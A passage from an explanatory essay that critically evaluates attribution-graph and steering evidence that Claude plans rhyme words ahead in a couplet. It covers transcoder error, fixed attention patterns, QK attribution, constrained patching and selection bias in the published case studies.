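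The errors are not spread evenly across layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in each of Qwen3-8B-Base's 36 layers, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last layer. Lindsey and colleagues usually found the more abstract features in the middle of their graphs, between features for the input tokens and features for the output. If the errors vary similarly across Claude's layers, the transcoder may be least accurate where abstract concepts are most common. Those concepts could well include a planned word, which the text doesn't yet contain.

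Letting the CLT distribute its active features across layers helped only slightly. It lowered the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling a CLT's number of features lowers the unexplained variance by about 11 percent of its value. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features.

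Results look better on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Qwen, since scores depend on the prompts and on how many features are active. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, a CLT with the JumpReLU design had the worst reconstruction of the four they tested but the second-best replacement score. They attribute its high replacement score to its larger number of active features, which provided more paths for influence.

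The size of the error is also a poor measure of its effect on the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement for Gemma 3 4B that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and applies a trained linear map to the result. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Adding further terms reduced the reconstruction error without bringing the probabilities closer. So some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the output, and the same may be true of some of what it misses. The experiment can't show which parts those are on a particular prompt.

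The part of the computation that counts as explained is also uncertain, because which features appear in a graph depends partly on chance in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the same model, changing only the random starting point, and looked for features that occurred in both. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only some 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for about 14 percent of feature activity. Nearly half of the matching features corresponded to single neurons. Features without a match can still represent recognizable concepts. These were per-layer transcoders for an open model, so the result may not carry over to Anthropic's CLT. Training a second CLT for Claude would test this directly, by showing whether "rabbit" features appear on the newline again.

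### What this means for the planned word

The steering result from Lindsey and colleagues holds even if the graph has large error nodes, because they steered the original model, whose MLPs still carry out the computation that the transcoder fails to imitate. Suppressing "rabbit" on the newline changed the wording at "like", so the suppressed activity had an effect on that word. A low completeness score would still make the graph a less reliable source of hypotheses.

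It is still unclear how much of the line the planned word explains. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs for two of its words, "like" and "rabbit". Even for "like", we don't know whether the "rabbit" features supplied most of the influence or a small part that happened to be decisive. The matrix used to compute the scores also gives each node's influence on the output, so the researchers could calculate that influence for the "rabbit" features at the newline. The result would describe only the local replacement model, but it would still show whether the line was built mainly around its ending or the ending made a small difference.

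The graph is also uncertain evidence about what produced the planned word. Both candidates trace back to rhyme features, which is one reason to doubt that "rabbit" came from the carrot alone. But error nodes may have supplied part of the input to the "rabbit" features, and that part could include an association with carrots. The finding that the features are active only on the newline is also uncertain, because earlier positions could have contained a representation of rabbits for which the CLT has no feature. The "habit" features and the placement of "green" at the end of the line are still difficult to explain by association, so the case for a rhyme-based choice remains good, though weaker than the diagram suggests.

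Finally, the model might have reached "rabbit" without the planned-word features. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, one route goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the couplet, "starving" and the rhyme in the first line could both make "rabbit" more likely at the last position, without any contribution from the newline.

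If suppression does more than remove a feature, it doesn't rule out that other routes could produce the planned word without that feature. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity before the output changed much. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. But a strongly negative value can also work against a word that other routes would have produced. To find out whether the other routes suffice, researchers would need to set the planned-word features to zero and see how often the line still ends in "rabbit".

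A small graph that leads to the right word doesn't settle this either. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for small parts of ten models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that could reproduce the whole model's predictions. About 0.1 percent of the connections between a model's components was enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1 percent, they recovered 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass, and recovering more took far more connections. They tested separately whether the model needs the connections they had selected, because other parts of the model might be able to produce the same word.

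## What does holding attention fixed hide?

An attribution graph includes error nodes, so researchers can measure how much influence comes from them, but it doesn't show why one position attends to another. A graph could have perfect completeness and replacement scores and still leave this out, because researchers compute both scores with the recorded attention patterns held fixed. This matters for the couplet because the "rabbit" features are active on the newline, and only attention can carry their effects to the positions where the model writes "like" and "rabbit".

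### Where a position looks and what it receives

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and have separate attention patterns. A head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines where a position looks. The position that is looking is the query, and every position it can look at is a key. From the vectors x at the two positions, the head computes a score for each pair, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

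score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ × W_QK × x(k)

weight(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) ÷ sum of exp(score(q, k′)) over all positions k′ up to q

The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the query position receives from the keys:

head output at q = sum over k of weight(q, k) × W_OV × x(k)

An edge in an attribution graph includes the OV part multiplied by the recorded attention weight. The QK part enters only through that weight, which is treated as a constant, so the graph can't show why a later position attended to the newline. It also doesn't show which heads moved the information, because each edge sums the contributions of all the heads, and chains of heads, that connect two features.

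### Graphs that miss the main step

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts on which holding attention fixed made their graphs uninformative. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Models do this by induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. The graph has edges running straight from "Sally" in the first sentence to the output "Sally", but it omits the important step, in which the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier methods had already explained this step in much smaller models.

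The other prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Claude correctly chose B, and the graph traced this answer to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the choice. The researchers could only guess at how the features directed attention to option B.

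Lindsey and colleagues report a similar gap in one of their main case studies, on how Claude gives the opposite of "small" in several languages. Features for antonyms are active at the end of the prompt, and they cause features for "small" to lead to features for "large", apparently by changing where attention heads attend. The graph can't represent that change, so the researchers drew the connection as a dotted line and called it a kind of "counterexample" to their method.

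Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which fixed attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and they chose case studies where attention was not the main part of the computation. We therefore can't estimate from the published examples how often it is. The antonym case shows that attention can matter even when the rest of a graph is informative.

### How later words reach the plan

In the couplet, some heads at the later positions might always attend to the latest newline, whatever information it holds. Or they might attend to it because it holds a planned ending and the line now needs one. The graph would be the same in both cases. Both are compatible with planning, since the definitions require only that the representation affects the later words. But in the second case, the planned word would also help determine when the model uses it.

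The same gap affects the start of the path, where the newline receives the rhyme from the end of the first line. Here the model has only one line to rhyme with, but in a poem with alternating rhymes, the third line has to rhyme with the first, not the second. A graph could show the rhyme arriving from the correct line without showing how the model chose it.

Holding attention fixed can also give the wrong size for an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later position attends to the newline with a weight of 0.8, and the planned-word signal at the newline is 5. Ignoring the OV part's own scaling, 4 arrives at the later position. If we halve the signal and keep attention fixed, 2 arrives. But the planned-word features might also increase the attention weight on the newline. If halving them lowers that weight to 0.2, only 0.5 arrives. With attention fixed, we would conclude that the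 later position loses half of the signal, when it would actually lose seven-eighths.

The newline's weight can fall from 0.8 to 0.2 without a very large change in its score. The weight goes from four times the combined weight of the other positions to a quarter of it, a factor of 16. Because weights depend exponentially on scores, this takes a drop of about 2.8 (the natural logarithm of 16) in the newline's score if the other scores stay the same.

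The weights sum to one, so the remaining 0.6 must go to other positions. If it goes to the last word of the first line, the later position receives more information about the rhyme, which might make "rabbit" likely again. Holding attention fixed would then exaggerate the effect of suppressing the plan. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found signs of such compensation on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. To stop the model from retrieving "Sally", they had to intervene on about 3 to 10 percent of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

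A planned word could also affect the line by changing where other positions attend, as the antonym features seem to do. For example, a position that has received "rabbit" from the newline might attend more to "hunger" or "carrot" as a result. The graph has no edges for this kind of influence, so it could understate the plan's role or miss a plan. The planning graphs that Hanna and Ameisen made for open models have the same limitation because they also use fixed attention patterns.

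### Was attention fixed during steering?

Steering experiments run on the original model, which normally recomputes its attention patterns. If researchers let it do so, their experiments would include the effects that the graph omits. But in their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues fixed attention patterns at their values from an unperturbed run. They did the same when they compared how the original model and the local replacement model respond to perturbations. Their measurements of mechanistic faithfulness therefore exclude any errors from fixing attention.

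Fixed attention also makes some of the tests easier to pass. A direct connection between two features in the graph consists of constant weights, which the original model also uses when its attention is fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say that steering is therefore "nearly forced" to confirm the connection. The real test is whether steering also has the expected effects further along the path.

The experiments on the couplet are less clear. Lindsey and colleagues say that they used the intervention procedure from the methods paper, but when they describe that procedure and the couplet, they don't say whether they fixed attention. Fixing it would have been simple when they measured the last word and left the rest of the line unchanged, because every position still had a recorded attention pattern. It would have been harder when they had the model rewrite whole lines, because once the model chooses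 a different first word, the original run has no attention patterns for the new text. The researchers could have let the model compute its own patterns, or run the unsteered model on each new text and copied its patterns. Neither group says which method the researchers used.

In the antonym study, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and injected synonym features, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym. If antonym features work by changing attention, this result hints that attention was free to change. But the researchers had to inject the synonym features at six times their usual activity, and at that strength the features may have worked differently.

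Whether attention was fixed affects how we interpret the sweep over token positions, in which steering toward "green" had an effect only at the newline. If attention was fixed, "green" on the word "hunger" could reach the last position only along connections already in use in the original run. With free attention, the model might have found "green" there and used it, so the lack of an effect at the positions in between would be weaker evidence that only the newline can hold a plan. The result for the position just before the last word, which counts against a last-moment choice, doesn't have this problem, because "green" was already where the model needed it.

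What the rewritten lines show also depends on whether attention was fixed. If attention was free, the lines ending in "green" show that the model still retrieved the planned word from the newline after the content there had changed, so its attention to the newline doesn't depend on "rabbit" in particular. If attention was fixed, they show only that the model uses "green" when the existing attention pattern delivers it. Researchers could measure the difference by running the same interventions on an open model with attention fixed and again with attention free.

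### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Four months after the original papers, Kamath and colleagues published a way to explain attention scores. They write the vector at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. The score multiplies the two vectors together, so it becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features:

score(q, k) = sum over i and j of a(i) × a(j) × (v(i)ᵀ × W_QK × v(j)) + bias and error terms

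Here i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position, a is a feature's activity, and v is its direction in the vector. The researchers call this decomposition QK attribution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature at the last position represents that the line needs its final word and has an activity of 2. The "rabbit" feature on the newline has an activity of 5, and the connection between the two is 0.56. Together they add 2 × 5 × 0.56 = 5.6 to the newline's score. Halving the "rabbit" feature's activity removes 2.8, the same drop that lowered the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 in the earlier example.

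To use these scores, researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. This is difficult in a graph made with transcoders, because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem with sparse autoencoders, which also learn sparse features but re-express the vector at a layer instead of imitating an MLP. With a set of features at every layer, each edge spans only one layer, and each path within it passes through at most one head. They can then calculate each head's contribution to the edge, which they call its head loading.

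Applied to the earlier failures, the method recovered much of what had been missing:

- **Induction:** At the second "Aunt", a small group of heads looked both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores for the selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.
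- **Multiple choice:** Heads at the end of the prompt were drawn to features for correct answers, especially when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing these features on the right answer and injecting them into the wrong ones. They still couldn't determine how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.
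- **Antonyms:** Features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt affected the attention of the heads that connect "small" to "large". When the researchers suppressed them on the French prompt, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict words close to "small", such as "faible".

It also matters which heads carry an edge. In a new example, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on "banana" contribute to both answers. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and another set does so when it doesn't, not because of differences between the features on "banana". Steering the color features that these heads use was enough to change "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds all the heads together would hide this mechanism.

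The method has drawbacks. With 100 active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head. Because the sparse autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, the MLPs' effects are also no longer linear, so an attribution through them may be hard to interpret or may hold only very near the original prompt. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that introduce features for the attention layers, but these accumulated more error, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

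Even a full account of one position's score doesn't explain its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of every other position. The newline might receive most of the attention because its own score is high or because something lowers the score of the rhyme word. The method calculates negative contributions, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. The published examples also leave out most effects of word order, such as a preference for the most recent matching name.

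Another approach is to train the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most of GPT-2's attention connections. On ten pruned attribution graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the attention behind each edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. But these graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

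### Tracing attention without a replacement model

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ACC++ that needs neither transcoders nor sparse autoencoders. It starts from a head that attends strongly from one position to another and looks for the cause. ACC++ breaks the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and calculates how much each earlier head, MLP or token embedding contributes along each direction. It removes these contributions one at a time in order of their estimated effect on the attention weight, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions count as the cause. It then repeats the process for any earlier heads among them.

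ACC++ recalculates the attention weight after each removal, so it accounts for competition between positions, and it needs only one run of the model for each prompt. However, its units don't come with the labels that researchers give to features. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the units and tested whether the descriptions fit better than chance. On a task about identifying people in a sentence, 63 percent of the descriptions passed in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 percent did in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

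The same task shows that a head can attend for different reasons on very similar prompts. For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct answer is "Kelly". One head in GPT-2 Small attends to "Kelly" using information that marks it as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first in the pair, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. So even a complete explanation of attention in the rabbit couplet might not hold for another couplet.

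Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Franco and colleagues report a planning case. An example from Franco and colleagues comes close. A model translating "a book and a card" into French has to complete "un livre et une" with "carte". The feminine article "une" agrees with "carte", but it is already in the prompt, so the trace explains only the noun. Tracing why the model would choose "une" over "un" would test whether the upcoming noun influenced the article.

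For the couplet, researchers could apply QK attribution at the position where Claude outputs "like" to see what draws its attention to the newline. If the "rabbit" features account for much of the score, experiments with fixed attention miss part of the plan's effect. If the score comes mostly from features that mark any newline, the model is probably retrieving whatever is stored there. ACC++ could address the same question in an open model that plans, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, so it couldn't explain the origin of the plan where an MLP produced it.

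## What do steering experiments establish about the model itself?

Steering tests a graph's hypotheses in the original model. But some results follow automatically from how Ameisen and colleagues steer, so the details of their procedure determine which results count as evidence.

### Constrained patching

If we steer a CLT feature by adding the change at every layer it writes to while the model runs, we can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output depends partly on layer 2's. Changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, and adding the feature's own contribution to layer 3 changes it again.

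Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a new activity for the feature, such as zero or the negative of its normal value, and a last layer for the intervention.
3. From the feature's decoder weights, they calculate how the new activity would change the MLP output at each layer up to that last one.
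4. They hold the MLP outputs in those layers at the changed values, then let the model compute its later layers for itself.

Suppose a graph has a connection from feature A to feature B, and the intervention on A ends at the layer where B gets its input. Up to that layer, the attention patterns are fixed and the MLP outputs change only by the amount the researchers put in. Suppose also that A has an activation of 4 and its connection to B has a weight of 0.5. Setting A to zero must then lower B's input by 2, even if the transcoder misrepresents how the original model works.

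The effect on C is a real test because the change has to pass from B to C through the original model's own MLPs, whose neurons might respond quite differently from transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways the expected effect can fail to appear beyond the last steered layer. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an effect that takes several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model.

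For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important validation. These changes are easy to interpret, and the procedure doesn't guarantee them. The researchers chose their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of steering, so they couldn't relabel a feature to suit its result. This precaution doesn't cover the choices of steering strength and layer, which I discuss below.

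The most important results on the couplet meet this standard, because the last word and the wording at "like" are both outputs. They show that changing certain activity on the newline changes those words in Claude, but not how the change reaches them, because the wording could have changed through a path that the graph doesn't contain.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers observe the effect of steering in the original model, but the features they manipulate belong to the transcoder. A "rabbit" feature corresponds to a set of directions in Claude's activity, one for each layer the feature writes to. Steering shows what happens when researchers push Claude's activity in those directions, but the directions may not function as a single unit in Claude.

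### How well do graphs predict the effects of steering?

Ameisen and colleagues also ran checks that don't depend on a chosen case study. In one, they set each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts to zero, one at a time. They used constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, then measured how much each downstream feature's activity changed relative to its original value. They compared these changes with the influence calculated from the graph along all paths between the two features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.72.

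So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. It also includes directly connected pairs, for which the procedure guarantees some agreement. A separate figure for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative about the paths that matter for planning.

In another check, also on 20 prompts, the researchers compared each feature's influence on the output with how much removing it changed the next-token probabilities. Influence along all paths predicted the change better than direct edges alone did, and direct edges predicted it better than the feature's activity did. This supports tracing paths with several steps.

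The broadest check measured mechanistic faithfulness. The researchers disturbed both the local replacement model and the original model at a single token position by steering an earlier feature, pushing along the direction that a feature reads from, or pushing in a random direction. They then compared how activity in the two models changed from its undisturbed values at each later layer.

One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a normalized squared error of about 0.4 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means their directions differed by about 37 degrees. If the researchers normalized by the squared size of the original model's change, two equally large changes with this cosine similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement model therefore seems to get the size of the effect about right at this distance,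 with most of the error in the direction.

The discrepancies grow over later layers, and the changes differ much more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the local replacement model holds its normalization divisors constant. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens a vector also increases the number the model divides it by, which limits the effect. Adding more features to the CLT made faithfulness slightly worse in direction and considerably worse in size.

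The researchers acknowledge that these measurements are somewhat at odds with the many case studies in which steering had the expected effect. One explanation is that the case studies are less demanding tests. In them, researchers usually steer several features at once and check whether other groups of features and the output move in the expected direction. A graph could pass such tests and still be wrong about how strong each effect is. The path from the newline to "rabbit" leads to the model's final layer, so we shouldn't rely on the graph for the size of the plan's effect.

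### The same output by a different mechanism

A replacement model can match the original's outputs by taking different steps. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph shows a chain of "Copenhagen" features in successive layers. Some of them activate a "Denmark" feature, after which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the chain with "Copenhagen" features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers, so the mutual reinforcement disappears from the graph. If the original model does rely on the chain and the reinforcement, the CLT is unfaithful to its computation even though it gives the right answer.

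We can't be sure which graph is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Researchers have therefore built toy models whose mechanism they do know. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. The function handles every number separately:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

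ReLU returns zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. Trained on random lists, the transcoder learned two features for each number. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognized this list and produced the whole answer. Training penalizes active features, so using one feature for the list results in a smaller penalty than using three. But the original function doesn't treat this list differently from any other.

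The two mechanisms give the same outputs on the repeated list but different outputs when we change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorizing feature adds up the first three entries and subtracts 2. On the repeated list, its activity is 1 and it outputs 1, 1, 1. If we lower the first entry to 0.5, its activity falls to 0.5 and all three outputs become 0.5, whereas the true function returns 0.5, 1, 1. Testing mechanistic faithfulness therefore requires comparing how the mechanisms respond to disturbances, as well as whether their original outputs match.

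Olah found that the problem largely went away when training also penalized differences in how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes in the input. He describes the note as very preliminary, and it isn't clear how well this would work on a language model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* likewise argues that disturbing a replacement model should have the same effect as disturbing the original, but it measures agreement on the most likely token and on next-token probabilities, which doesn't test this directly.

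*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a failure closer to the Copenhagen example. The researchers built a two-layer model that takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines their results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs straight to the answer. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

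The cause is again the penalty on active features. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. The researchers estimate that the penalty for a feature that writes to N layers is about √N times the penalty for one that writes to a single layer, whereas using separate features in N layers would multiply the penalty by N. Training can therefore favor a CLT that skips intermediate steps.

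Real models show signs of the same thing. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers. The researchers call this evidence indirect because the true mechanisms are unknown. Their toy model is also small enough for a lookup table to cover every case, which would be much harder with ordinary text.

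Steering may not expose a skipped step. If we suppress one of the toy CLT's first-layer features by constrained patching in both layers, the answer changes as the graph predicts, but only because we wrote the change into the second layer ourselves. If we patch only the first layer, the second will compute its own response from the altered comparisons, and the answer may well change in the same way. Either result would seem to confirm the false direct connection. To find the missing step, we would need to stop the second layer from reading the first layer's results, which is the kind of test the LessWrong post recommends.

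For the couplet, this makes the order of the steps less certain than their location. The CLT could merge several steps that Claude carries out on the newline, such as finding the rhyme and then finding a word with that rhyme. But each CLT feature reads from and writes to a single token position, so merging layers can't move a step from the end of the line back to the newline.

### Steering strength and the choice of layer

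Researchers often have to steer features well outside their normal range. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing one feature for a word's initial letter had little effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its normal activity did have an effect. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. A CLT feature is never negative in ordinary use, so no text could put it in the state these experiments create.

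Injections can be just as unnatural. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonym features with synonym features, Claude gave synonyms only once the injected features reached about four times their usual activity. This threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese, which suggests a consistent mechanism. But the features couldn't change the answer at the strength they have when Claude is asked for a synonym. For their couplet experiments, Hanna and Ameisen set the original rhyme features to −3 times their activity and the new ones to 7 times, values they found by manual search.

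If injecting "green" produces a sensible line that ends in "green", general disruption is a poor explanation, however strong the injection. Strength is a bigger problem when we want to know how much the model normally relies on a feature. The best evidence for that comes from setting the feature to zero, as Hanna and Ameisen did in sentences that require "an" before a noun such as "accountant". Setting the noun's features to zero, without making them negative, was enough to make "an" less likely.

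Another problem is that Ameisen and colleagues typically try ending the intervention at several different layers and use the layer that gives the largest effect. They have reason to search, because the features for "Analytics" in the acronym example act mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. An intervention that extends into those layers holds their MLP outputs fixed and blocks the effect that the researchers want to measure.

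But reporting the largest of many effects makes a false positive more likely. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 5 percent chance of producing an impressive effect at any one layer. If we try 20 layers and the results are independent, the chance of at least one such effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Results from real layers are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but we don't know by how much. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another, or by running the same search on random features and comparing the results.

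Ma and Rui report results for every layer. When they replaced the activity at the newline in Gemma-3-27B with activity from another couplet, the model used that couplet's rhyme in 63 percent of samples at the best layer. Replacing the activity at all layers at once, which avoids choosing a layer, gave 67 percent in Gemma and 7 percent or less in the other 13 models. The effect in Gemma therefore does not depend on choosing the best layer, although the test used only five pairs of prompts.

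### Using a plan and forming one

Injecting a word shows that a model can use a plan it is given, but not that it forms plans by itself. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude continue a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Claude's own second line ended in "night". When they injected "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light". Claude could evidently write toward a word that it had little reason to choose. But the injection would have worked just as well if Claude had improvised the original line and had never represented "night" on the newline.

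The same distinction applies to an experiment in which Hanna and Ameisen steered models as they continued 100 simple children's stories. The researchers steered with features that promote a particular word and that had been active before that word in a couplet. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to accommodate the word, such as "in the night", although the stories gave them no reason to plan for it. The result shows that the models have some of the mechanisms for planning, so Hanna and Ameisen describe the behavior as planning that steering can elicit.

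To show that a model has formed a plan, we need to find the representation in an undisturbed run and then show that removing it affects the output. We have both kinds of evidence for the carrot couplet. Suppressing the "rabbit" features is therefore more important than injecting "green" for establishing whether Claude plans, even though the injection has the more striking result.

Even replacing activity with activity from another real run leaves some doubt about what the model normally does. Ma and Rui say it remains open whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the newline or does so only when they insert a different rhyme there. I think their results favor normal use. Replacing the activity on the last word of the first line changes the rhyme up to about layer 30. After that, it has little effect, while replacing the newline's activity becomes effective. If later positions were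 still getting the rhyme from the last word in those layers, replacing the activity there should have changed the rhyme. But the newline may not be the only source. Maar and colleagues found that steering the newline in this model and Gemma 2 9B was somewhat less effective than steering the last word, and they suggest that some information reaches later positions without passing through the newline.

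### Which controls would help?

The most basic control is to steer random features, or push in random directions, with the same strength. This control matters more for suppression than for injection, because many disturbances might stop a model from writing "rabbit" but very few would make it write "green". Hanna and Ameisen used random features as a baseline in their test of "a" and "an". Setting random active features to zero occasionally made the correct article less likely, so some of the harm from suppression may be general disruption. Increasing random features did not improve performance, but increasing the features for the planned noun to five times their normal activity greatly improved it when the correct article was "an".

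They also repeated the experiment with all the model's other features held constant, so that the noun features could affect the article only directly. The effects became much weaker, and increasing the noun features hurt as often as it helped. This addresses the weakness of constrained patching, because it shows that the indirect effects are real and account for most of the noun features' influence on the article.

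Ma and Rui tested whether any replacement of activity would change the rhyme. When they replaced the activity at the last word of the first line with zeros or with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the models almost never produced the target rhyme. When they used activity from a line with the target rhyme, the models produced it in up to 96 percent of samples for Gemma-3-27B and 90 percent for Qwen3-32B. This activity came from a real run, so its strength was within the normal range.

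Lindsey and colleagues do not describe testing random features on the couplet, so their account does not show how often an arbitrary intervention would change the line. Ameisen and colleagues did use random directions, but only to compare the replacement model with the original. The injections partly compensate for the missing control, since each led to its own word. The change at "like" is weaker evidence because, although suppressing "rabbit" gave a line that suits "habit", as the planning account predicts, a random disturbance of the same size might also have disrupted the simile.

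A better test would replace "rabbit" with another animal. "His hunger was like a starving" can end in "fox" as easily as in "rabbit", so if the planned word determines the wording, injecting "fox" should change the ending but leave "like" in place. Injecting "habit" at the same strength should remove "like". If both injections removed it, the more likely explanation would be that they had disrupted the model's processing. To keep the injected activity within its normal range, researchers could take the activity for each word from a poem in which Claude had planned that word.

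## How many prompts does the original claim of planning rest on?

Even if every test on the rabbit couplet is sound, the tests cover only one line of verse. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, makes the broader claim that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". The summary says that the evidence comes from poetry but not how often the planning occurs. In the research paper, Lindsey and colleagues say that the model "often" activates features for candidate rhyme words before it writes a line. The evidence for "often" is a rough share of an unstated number of poems and an injection test on 25 poems.

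### How the examples were chosen

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. They call their published examples "success cases" and "existence proofs", and say they are "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

The one-quarter success rate covers prompts of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often the method works on poems, and it isn't an estimate of how often Claude plans. On most of the remaining prompts, the researchers didn't get a satisfying explanation, which isn't evidence for or against planning. But choosing examples by how readable their graphs are can give a misleading impression of how common a mechanism is.

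Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model plans on 20 of 100 poems. Plans that run through a few strong features produce readable graphs, so researchers can interpret the graphs for 12 of those 20 poems but only 13 of the other 80. Of the 25 readable graphs, 12 show planning, so the model appears to plan about half the time when the true rate is one in five. The bias could also run the other way. If plans often worked by changing attention, which the graphs leave out, poems with plans would be harder to interpret, and planning would look rarer than it is.

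Anthropic says the researchers set out to show that Claude didn't plan ahead, so we can rule out that they searched through prompts until one showed planning. They also tried to pick their case studies before running follow-up experiments, which limits how much the results could have influenced the choice. Even so, once they had found planning, they were more likely to publish a couplet with a clean graph than one with a messy graph.

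Samples are small partly because the work is slow. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model label the features and group them into supernodes, which cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They applied this to 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, using the open model Gemma 2 2B. A second language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers used its ratings to pick 10 to review by hand. They found two interesting, and one of those suggested planning.

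That prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This is fairly weak evidence of planning. "North Fork" is a common kind of river name, so the idea of a river helps to predict "Fork" itself, and the model may not have been preparing for "River". One graph in 1,000 also doesn't give a rate, because nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand and the filter selected graphs for being interesting, not for showing planning. Automation makes the pool of graphs larger, but researchers can't calculate a rate unless they count the same thing in every graph.

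### Half of an unknown number of poems

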